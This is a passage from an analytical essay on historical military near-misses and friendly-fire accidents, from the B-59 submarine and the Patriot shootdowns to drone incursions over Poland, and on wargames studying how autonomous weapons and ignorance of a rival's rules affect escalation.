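On the evening of 27 October, B-59 had to surface because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff. By Arkhipov's account, American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above them, searchlights dazzled them and automatic cannon fired more than 300 shells. The National Security Archive (2022) has reconstructed what probably happened next. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly.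 Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and firing past the submarine. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Historians have told this story in very different ways. When it became widely known in 2002, the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (quoted in Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) retells a popular version in which three officers voted on whether to fire while depth charges exploded around them, and Arkhipov voted no. The Archive's later account has no vote and places the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced.

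The evidence for Savitsky's order is second-hand. Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit, was inside the submarine. Ryurik Ketov, who described the scene on the tower in a 2012 interview, commanded a different submarine. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997, and did not say whether the captain had called for a nuclear weapon. He said that a captain might have dived by instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. The commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962.

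Together, these accounts make it very likely that Savitsky mistook the American signals for an attack, and fairly likely that he called for the torpedo. Nobody can know whether the crew would have fired it.

If Savitsky panicked underwater, the missing notice explaining the practice depth charges might have prevented the episode had it reached him. It might not have reassured him much if he panicked on the tower, under searchlights and cannon fire.

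This is the clearest historical case of ignorance as a cause. The two navies could have kept their different rules with much less danger if Savitsky had known the signals and the Americans had known about the torpedo. But some of the danger came from the rules themselves. A nuclear torpedo on a submarine that often could not reach Moscow would have been risky whatever the US Navy did. The crews were also in poor condition to make sound decisions. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and failing equipment on the submarines.

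#### The U-2 shot down over Cuba

Earlier that Saturday, a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Soviet plan for defending the island included 24 batteries of these anti-aircraft missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Their crews were supposed to fire only if the Americans attacked. Anderson was taking photographs, but the Soviet officers expected an invasion at any moment. Two generals could not reach their commander, so they ordered the launch themselves, and Moscow learned of it afterwards.

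Kennedy and his advisers knew none of this, and took the shot as a sign that Moscow had decided to escalate. A few days earlier, they had agreed in principle that American aircraft would destroy any missile site that shot down a U-2. Kennedy postponed the attack, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles.

Of these episodes, this one is most like the misreading in the strait, where B's staff attribute a shot to leaders who never ordered it. B's staff were wrong about A's rule, while the Americans were roughly right about the Soviet rule but expected Soviet officers to follow it more closely than they did. If Moscow had published its orders, Kennedy would have had even more reason to think the shot was deliberate.

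The generals almost certainly acted without Moscow's permission. It is less clear whether they broke their orders or used discretion their orders allowed, since they believed an attack was close. Neither a difference between the two countries' rules nor a dangerous Soviet rule explains the shot well. A stricter written rule would have helped only if it had changed what the two worried generals did when they could not reach their superior.

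#### The interceptors over Alaska

On the same day another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, got lost on a flight from Alaska to the North Pole and strayed over Siberia. He realised how far off course he was when he picked up balalaika music on the radio.

American and Soviet air defences each followed a procedure that made sense by itself. The United States had raised its forces' alert level earlier that week to DEFCON 3, two steps below the highest. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, an American squadron of F-102 interceptors then replaced its conventional missiles with nuclear ones. Soviet MiG fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot down Maultsby's U-2. Two of the nuclear-armed F-102s flew towards the MiGs to guide Maultsby home and, as HistoryNet describes, to keep the MiGs out of American airspace.

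The MiG pilots had no way of knowing what the F-102s carried, and Soviet commanders could not be sure that a single aircraft crossing their coast that day had strayed off course. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that they might have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska, and the MiGs and F-102s never met.

It is still unclear how close this came to disaster. Vanity Fair reconstructed the flight in 2008 from interviews, the pilot's unpublished journals and a few newly found documents, because the official American investigation was still secret. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan stresses how little prevented the F-102 pilots from firing a nuclear missile. Each flew alone and could fire without help, so the main safeguard was the pilot's discipline.

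Sagan found a similar problem at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which Arms Control Wonk also recounts. When the alert began, one Atlas long-range missile there was ready for a test launch. Crews put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, but the test went ahead as scheduled on 26 October. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads, it could have mistaken the launch for the start of a war.

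In both episodes, the danger came mainly from rules that are dangerous whatever the other side does. Even if the Soviet Union had had the same alert procedures as the United States and known every detail of the American ones, two F-102s would still have carried nuclear weapons towards a group of MiGs. Some of the ignorance was also within the American government. The officers who planned the routine flight and the missile test were not trying to send Moscow a signal, and the leaders managing the crisis in Washington were not thinking about either operation.

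### Pristina airfield, June 1999

NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo ended in June 1999 with an agreement that Serbian forces would leave and peacekeepers would enter. Russia wanted to join the peacekeeping force, but insisted that its troops take orders only from Russian commanders. General Wesley Clark commanded NATO's troops, but the senior officer of each national contingent could refuse an order on their government's behalf, a veto known as a "red card".

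NATO did not know what the Russians planned, and some senior Russian officers may not have known either. Bisenic, in *FEUILLETON 25 years of NATO bombing of Serbia (41)*, concludes from a Russian general's statements that the General Staff in Moscow either had not been told about the troop movement or opposed it. The head of the military's international cooperation department, who usually arranged foreign visits, apparently led the movement. A NATO officer who assumed that the whole Russian high command supported it could easily have been wrong.

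*Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (Fox, 1999) recounts that on Friday 11 June, Clark ordered British and French airborne troops to seize the airfield at Pristina before the Russians could reach it. The operation did not happen, and about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airfield hours before NATO arrived. Clark then wanted to block the runways to stop transport planes from landing reinforcements.

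Several people slowed General Wesley Clark down. Admiral James Ellis, the American in charge of NATO's southern command, was reluctant to land helicopters on the runways and said that General Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, would not like it, according to a Newsweek report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999). According to Wikipedia's *Incident at Pristina airport*, an American brigade used its own right to opt out and changed its mind two hours later, but by then bad weather had made the operation impossible.

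On Sunday 13 June, Clark and Jackson argued at Jackson's headquarters in Skopje. Jackson pointed out that the Russians were isolated, that Moscow could not reinforce them by air and that the peace agreement had depended on Russian support. Clark repeated the order and Jackson refused it. The Independent reported that both appealed to their governments, but only Jackson got the backing he wanted.

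Meanwhile, the United States asked Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria to keep Russian aircraft out of their airspace, according to Periskopi's *NATO clash Russia for Pristina Airport*. With that airspace closed, Russia could not fly in reinforcements, so NATO had much less reason to block the runways.

Accounts disagree about what Jackson refused, and when. The Independent's 1999 report links his remark about the Third World War to the plan to seize the airfield before the Russians arrived, while later accounts link it to the runways. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the Sunday Times dated the remark to 24 June, after the most dangerous days had passed.

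Jackson also may not have prevented a battle, because the two hundred isolated Russian soldiers might have backed down if British vehicles had blocked the runway. Political leaders in London were unwilling to move tanks close to the Russians, so they might have stopped the operation even if Jackson had obeyed. Clark's concern was reasonable too. If Russia had flown in thousands of troops, it might have taken control of part of Kosovo, and removing them would have been far more dangerous than blocking an empty runway. Adrian Freer, who commanded the British paratroopers, told Prishtina Insight 25 years later that the situation had been "extremely tense".

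National vetoes gave several people a chance to object before anyone fired, so the difference in rules was probably protective in this case. Obstructing armed Russians at close range would have been dangerous however the Russians organised their command.

A common baseline would preserve this protection because each ally could still add its own veto. Giving one commander control of every ally's weapons might prevent some confusion between allies, but it would remove the protection.

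### The limits of analogy

We cannot tell from these cases how often clashing procedures lead to war, because historians and journalists wrote about them for ending in disaster or seeming to come close. They rarely write about a submarine that surfaced when asked and went home. The best-known cases would look much the same whether such encounters go badly wrong one time in ten or one time in ten thousand.

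Secrecy distorts the sample in the other direction. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years, and other crews may have succeeded in hiding similar incidents.

Only one of the crises, that of 1914, ended in war, and its causes are the most disputed. Historians have argued about them for over a century, and each period of agreement has been fragile and short, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. Van Evera, for instance, blames a widespread belief in the power of attack, which made leaders fear any delay. If he is right, the same mobilisation plans might have been much less dangerous if Europe's generals had expected defenders to win.

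A lesson from history can be useful even if it is doubtful. Before the missile crisis, Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which describes leaders dragged into war by military schedules, and the book made him more wary of letting the same thing happen. An essay quoted on Upcarta contrasts 1914, the standard example of states mistaking each other's precautions for aggression, with 1938, the standard example of failing to recognise real aggression. A president who had 1938 in mind instead might have bombed the missile site after Anderson's death.

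People caused most of the delays in these crises, which is the biggest difference from autonomous weapons. In 1914 governments had days to exchange telegrams, although they used the time badly. Kennedy could postpone an air strike overnight, and Clark and Jackson could argue for most of a weekend. On B-59, a man standing in a stairway may have caused a crucial delay of a few seconds.

People also caused some of the danger. A machine would not have been exhausted by heat or frightened by searchlights, and one programmed to fire only if attacked might have let Anderson's U-2 pass. An uncrewed B-59 programmed to fire its torpedo once its hull was holed would not have fired on 27 October, because none of the 300 shells hit it. But one badly aimed shell could have made it fire, and Arkhipov would not have been aboard to notice that the Americans were only signalling.

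## Accidents and incidents with fielded weapons

Accident investigators usually have better evidence than historians of a secret crisis. They can recover wreckage, replay radar tapes and question witnesses under oath, although a witness who may face prosecution has a reason to slant their testimony. In the best-documented accidents, crews hit aircraft from their own side.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

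On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, including British, French and Turkish officers. Both pairs of aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which a coalition protected Iraqi Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. The crew of a single AWACS radar aircraft was directing both pairs.

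The two services had equipped and briefed their crews differently. The table combines details from GAO's review of the Air Force's investigation, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), and an engineering study by Leveson, Allen and Storey, *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

| | Black Hawk crews | F-15 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Basic IFF code | 42, for flights over Turkey | 52, for the no-fly zone |
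| Radio channel | For flights to and from the zone | For flights inside the zone |
| Radio type | Ordinary | HAVE QUICK, which resists jamming |
| Order of entry | Could enter before the fighters, under a special exception | Expected to enter first, because nobody had told them of the exception |
| Helicopter flight times | Depended on each day's needs | Daily orders gave only "as required" |

The Black Hawk pilots did not know that the zone had its own IFF code. They had stayed on the other radio channel because their radios lacked HAVE QUICK, and the operation's commander had accepted this as a safety measure. The F-15 pilots had instructions to switch to ordinary radio mode for several types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list, so the crews could not have talked to each other even on the same channel.

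The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. The lead pilot detected something flying low and slowly, queried its IFF and got no steady reply. He reported it twice to the AWACS. Its controllers first answered that they had no radar contact there, then that they did. They never mentioned friendly helicopters. Each fighter made one pass to look. The lead pilot saw the Black Hawks, which had extra fuel tanks on their sides, for three or four seconds and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed helicopter. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement.

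GAO found that the president of the Air Force's investigation board was mistaken in blaming the missing reply on the different IFF codes. Given the settings the pilots described, their equipment should have shown a reply on some attempts whatever code the helicopters were using. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' IFF signals at the time. A second, encrypted IFF mode should also have identified the helicopters, but the lead pilot saw the correct response for only about a second, and investigators never established why it disappeared.

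The pilots also had time to consult a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who could have stopped the attack. Their orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to him, but they did not. He knew about the interception but did not expect them to fire so soon. The operation's mission director told GAO that the helicopters were so slow that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them inside the zone. Some commanders thought the pilots hurried because F-16s from a rival squadron were due in 10 to 15 minutes and might have shot the helicopters down first. Analysts are probably right to fear that autonomous weapons will leave people too little time to think, but the pilots in this case did not use the time they had.

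#### Drift and control

Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, attributed the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* to what he called practical drift, in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. For example, AWACS crews had one controller for aircraft on their way to the zone and another for aircraft inside it, but they had stopped passing helicopters from the first to the second because helicopters usually stayed near the boundary. This saved work and did no harm until two helicopters flew deep into Iraq. The first controller thought they were still near the boundary. Their pilots had given their destination by a code word, and he did not look up which town it meant.

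Leveson and colleagues ask instead which safety rule each level of command should have enforced, and why it failed to. They dispute one detail of Snook's account, his claim that the handover was missed because a broken computer terminal had separated the two controllers. Crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side, so repairing the terminal would have changed little. Someone senior needed to decide who was responsible for Army helicopters in airspace run by the Air Force.

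The task force's commander wrongly believed this coordination was already happening. He flew with an F-16 squadron, saw helicopter flight times in its daily orders and assumed that every squadron received them. The F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 pilots never flew that low, so nobody had requested the times for them.

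The Air Force maintained that the pilots had followed their rules of engagement. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, argues that if so, the rules may have been seriously deficient. She also describes poor training in the rules. Leveson and colleagues found that briefings had simplified the rules and left out what to do about defectors or aircraft in distress.

Commanders began making changes within a day. They added helicopter flight times to the daily orders, restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters, put compatible radios in the Black Hawks and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. It was sensible to address missing information, incompatible equipment and a permissive rule together, but it is therefore impossible to tell which remedy mattered most.

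The lead pilot later acknowledged that the Hind helicopters he thought he saw could have been Syrian or Iranian. If they had been, the same three-second look could have led to an American attack on a country the no-fly zone did not target.

### The Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot system's software was the first to misidentify the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British inquiry's findings.

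The Patriot's computer classifies an object partly by how it flies and whether it answers IFF signals. The Tornado's descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. Programmers had based the profile on missiles from around the world, so it was very broad. The inquiry thought the profile should have covered only the kinds of missile Iraq was likely to have.

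The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little training in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

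Either of two IFF modes could have saved the aircraft. The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had never loaded the codes for the simpler mode. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

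The British report describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They lacked this information because of the missing equipment, not because of a secrecy rule such as a NOFORN marking. The inquiry thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture.

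British and American investigators agreed that the Patriot crew had followed their rules but emphasised different faults. US Central Command said that the failure of the Tornado's IFF had led the Patriot to misidentify it (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training or communications. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings, told Parliament that the Patriot's rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British emphasis is more useful for preventing another accident, because some IFF sets will always fail in a large air campaign, and a rule that treats a steep descent without an IFF reply as an attack will eventually kill another aircrew.

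#### A human decision that the machine completed

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to *Army of None* (2018), by former US Army officer Paul Scharre, commanders had tried to prevent Patriots from firing on their own after the Tornado's loss by keeping the launchers on standby. On 2 April the system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without intending to fire yet. But the battery's computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

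On this account, the crew believed that a person still held release authority, but a software setting had already given it to the machine. An outside observer who knew the commanders' order about standby would have concluded that the Patriots had a human in the loop, even though the decision people were making was not whether to fire.

A third incident, on 24 March, hurt nobody but more closely resembled the misreading in the strait. The pilot of an American F-16 was warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, assumed it belonged to an Iraqi missile battery and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Within the same two weeks, a Patriot crew had also mistaken an ally's aircraft for a missile attacking its radar.

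A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. But Iraq fired only nine of those at defended areas, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. If the software had recognised every real missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in a thousand, it would still have raised more than four false alarms for each real attack, so a crew trained to trust its alarms would usually have been wrong to do so.

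The board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed poorly and that the networks did not combine data from different sensors into one picture. It also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attack its designers had expected, rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions.

### Friendly fire in 2026

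These accidents still happen with newer equipment. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official American account, attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

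CENTCOM did not specify the weapon. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace. If so, a pilot made the mistake, and the case would reveal little about automated air defence. The official statement also gives no cause, so it is not evidence that different IFF procedures or poor data sharing were to blame.

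CENTCOM's statement is better evidence of how allies react, because it thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their support while blaming them for destroying three US aircraft. Iran's armed forces claimed to have hit an American aircraft that crashed in Kuwait, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff denied that enemy fire was responsible. The United States and Iran were already at war, so the false claim probably mattered little. During a tense peace, a government that falsely claimed such a hit could provoke retaliation for a mistake made by the victim's own ally.

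US forces also continue to fire on one another. In December 2024, the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea while trying to intercept Houthi missiles (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), written within days of the incident, compares the ship's crew with the F-15 pilots of 1994 and suggests that both saw enemies because they expected to. This was a guess about the crew's state of mind, but a reasonable one given the recent missile and drone attacks.

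On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. This finding is preliminary, and CENTCOM has not explained how the error happened. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that an uncrewed boat rescued the pilot. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) notes that CENTCOM took two days to give any public explanation, although both aircraft were American and the pilot had survived. A's admirals might need longer, because foreign sailors would have died and there would be a machine to examine.

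### An Indian missile in Pakistan

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals that have fought several wars, so an accidental missile launch between them carries a greater risk of escalation than a mistake between allies. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

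Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and in August the government dismissed three of them. India was truthful in calling the launch an accident, but its first explanation of the cause was incomplete at best.

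Pakistan needed a telephone call in the minutes after the accidental launch. The two militaries had a hotline, but Bloomberg reported that India did not use it to warn Pakistan. A 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to tell each other promptly about accidents with nuclear weapons, but this missile was not carrying one. Extending their agreement on announcing ballistic missile tests to cruise missiles would be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would not have helped here, because nobody can give three days' notice of an accident.

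Pakistan did not retaliate, but it demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. Bloomberg also reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to strike back with a similar missile but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. If that is accurate, Pakistan held back because officers noticed that the evidence did not fit an attack. There was only one missile, it did little damage, and nothing followed it. The two armies had also been observing a renewed ceasefire in Kashmir for about a year.

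The launch resulted from a failure in India's own procedures, not from a difference between the two countries' rules. India's silence left Pakistan to work out the explanation for itself. The missile was not choosing a target, so the case is about accidental launches in general rather than autonomy.

### Missiles and drones over NATO territory

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, which would have meant that Russia had killed civilians in a NATO country. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces. Polish and NATO leaders waited a few hours and used allied radar data to check who had fired. By the next day, they had concluded that the missile was probably a Ukrainian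 air-defence missile that had gone astray, although Ukraine's president initially disputed this.

In a larger incident on the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down a few of them, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over the alliance's territory. Many of the drones were cheap decoys. Nobody died, and the worst damage to a house apparently came from a missile that a Polish fighter had fired at a drone.

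Polish leaders considered the incursion deliberate. Russia's defence ministry said that it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and President Trump suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake. Poland's chief of staff confirmed that Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned the Polish military that drones were heading towards Poland. He found the help surprising but useful. Hostile neighbours can evidently share data without a treaty, at least when one of them wants to avoid having drones shot down on its border without explanation.

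#### Who could shoot, and when

Four nights later a Russian drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Romanian F-16s followed it and did not fire. The defence minister said the pilots had permission to shoot it down but decided not to because of the risk to people below. Romania had passed a law earlier that year allowing its forces to shoot down drones in peacetime, but its defence council did not approve the detailed rules for applying the law until 25 September, after both incidents.

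Before September, Lithuania's forces could shoot down an intruding drone only in limited circumstances, such as when it posed a threat. Two Russian drones had crossed the border in July, one of them carrying explosives. On 23 September, parliament allowed the military to shoot down any uncrewed aircraft that violated the country's airspace. Germany was more restrictive. Its armed forces could help the police by forcing an aircraft away or firing warning shots, but generally could not shoot it down in peacetime. That autumn, the German cabinet backed changes to give the police and the armed forces more power to stop drones.

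For a while, then, the law on how to respond to an intruding drone differed from one ally to another. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that commanders would decide in real time whether to fire on intruding aircraft, based on the threat the aircraft posed. That leaves room for judgment, but a Russian officer could not easily tell whether an ally that held fire was being cautious, lacked legal authority or had failed to get a clear shot. An officer who attributed Lithuania's earlier restraint to timidity would have been wrong, and might have been surprised when the law changed.

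There is no good evidence that these differences made the incidents more dangerous. Romania hesitated to fire, and the drone left without anyone being hurt. Poland fired more readily and destroyed drones, but killed no Russians. The changes in law brought some allies' rules closer together, but by making it easier to fire. That may be reasonable against uncrewed aircraft. It would be much riskier if tired crews began to treat crewed aircraft the same way, or if somebody decided to attack a nearby ship carrying a drone's operators.

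NATO treated crewed aircraft differently. When three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace on 19 September, allied jets intercepted them without firing. Poland and Estonia each requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which any ally can do when it feels threatened, but neither asked for a collective military response. NATO also sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. These measures let the governments respond without attacking Russia. Russia also had reason to avoid fighting NATO while its army was occupied in Ukraine.

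The Polish case fits Leys's expectation that clashes between machines put less pressure on leaders to retaliate. But it is not evidence of how autonomous weapons behave. Most of the drones appear to have followed routes that people set before launch, unlike the drone that apparently chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, and people decided which drones the NATO pilots should shoot down.

### How much the lack of escalation proves

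The friendly-fire cases are strong evidence that incompatible procedures, poor communication and too much trust in software can kill allies, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such deaths start wars. Britain was not going to attack the United States for shooting down a Tornado, whatever the inquiry found. Most of the deaths also happened during wars or armed patrols already under way, and the governments concerned could investigate together. The British inquiry had access to American witnesses, which B would be unlikely to get from A.

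Incidents between rivals are more informative. These include the BrahMos launch, the drones over Poland and Turkey's deliberate shooting down of a Russian bomber in November 2015, after what Turkey said was a 17-second violation of its airspace. One of the crew died. Russia imposed economic sanctions and sent more air defences to Syria but did not attack Turkey. Przewodów also belongs in this group because many people believed for several hours that Russia had killed two Poles.

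None of the four incidents led to a wider war, which makes it hard to argue that a single misread or accidental strike usually does. Four cases cannot establish much more than that. If the chance of war after each such incident were as high as 53%, four in a row would still end peacefully about one time in twenty. By the same test, 20 peaceful incidents would lower the upper limit to about 14%, and roughly 300 would lower it to 1%. The true figure is almost certainly well below 53%, but that judgment rests on what is known about governments' fear of war, not on these four incidents.

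Counting every stray drone along Ukraine's borders would lengthen the list and make the resulting number misleadingly reassuring, because no government was likely to go to war over a decoy in a field. The incidents are also not independent, since the same leaders handled several of them and their caution in one may reflect what they learned from another.

The larger problem is that the calmest cases least resemble the feared one. In all four, people had hours or days to decide on a response, so they provide no evidence about a rival whose machines fire back in seconds. Neither side was expecting an immediate all-out attack from the other, and the calculation for B's staff in the strait depended heavily on that expectation.

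In May 2025, during four days of fighting, India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for the Nur Khan base carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. But if the 2022 maintenance accident had happened during that fighting, a lone missile would not have seemed odd, and Pakistani officers would have had far less reason to think it had been launched by mistake.

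## Wargames and simulations

Researchers can repeat the same crisis in a wargame and change one condition, which isn't possible with real events such as July 1914 or the drones over Poland. Several teams have used games, surveys and simulations in this way to study automated weapons and AI advisers. None gave each side its own rule on who or what may fire and then varied the two rules separately. Their results are still relevant to some of the steps by which differing rules could lead to war, especially how people act when they don't know what a rival's machines can do.

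### Games played by people

RAND ran an exploratory wargame of a conventional conflict for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could set how autonomous their systems were, and they used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

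RAND also suggested that different mixes of people and machines could affect how a conflict escalates. This is close to the claim that differing national rules could lead to war, but the game could not test that claim. The players chose their own settings during the conflict, so it is impossible to tell whether a particular combination caused the escalation or whether any sufficiently fast weapon would have.

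A software setting can serve as a signal only if its owner announces it and the rival believes the announcement. Sacks thinks openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could show determination, because people would no longer decide whether to respond if the rival crossed a red line. In the strait, however, B's staff might take such an announcement as preparation for an attack.

Sacks favours demonstrating new autonomous weapons in large exercises over hiding them, because a rival that sees one new capability may suspect there are others. This gives A a selfish reason to show B what its boats can do, but not to reveal what triggers them. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Sacks draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea that a rivalry is "doubly dangerous" when the two are hard to tell apart and attacking first brings an advantage.

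Another game suggests why a military might abandon a strict rule on autonomous weapons. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game so that small American and Russian forces could fight with robotic vehicles (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that opponents could easily exploit, and they did worse than fully autonomous or crewed ones. The game included jamming, and the result is consistent with the war in Ukraine, where jamming has created pressure towards autonomy. The game did not examine escalation.

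People seem to respond less angrily to losing a machine than to losing a crew. The Forge summarises wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft in a comparable situation. This supports Leys's argument about clashes between machines, but it gives little reason to expect mild retaliation in the strait, where the victims of the machine's fire were people.

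CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from 2023 that come closest to testing the effect of ignorance about a rival's military AI. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised Green, a nuclear-armed state. Green's ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that it told only one group how advanced Purple's military AI was. Purple's moves were scripted and grew more violent in each of three rounds.

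In the opening crisis, both groups combined diplomacy with economic and military pressure, and CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how forceful they were. The group that knew less about Purple's AI made fewer of the mildest moves (4, against the other group's 10) and more mid-range ones (23 against 14), apparently to probe Purple's abilities. The difference between the groups became statistically significant after Purple launched widespread conventional strikes, some of them on early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while the others hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons.

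This is weak evidence that ignorance about a rival's machines makes people more aggressive once fighting has begun. CSIS reported about six statistical comparisons and found a significant difference in only one. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The timing is also surprising, because in the invented calculation for B's staff, knowing the rule helped most while relations were calm. The players also lacked knowledge of Purple's AI in general, rather than specifically of whether its weapons could fire without a person.

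### Threats from a machine

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) varied human control directly, but only on one side. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its troops with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the arrangement, so respondents had little reason to doubt it.

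Among 800 members of the public, the automatic threat raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived risk of a mistaken launch by about 13 points. Strong opposition to crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automatic threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

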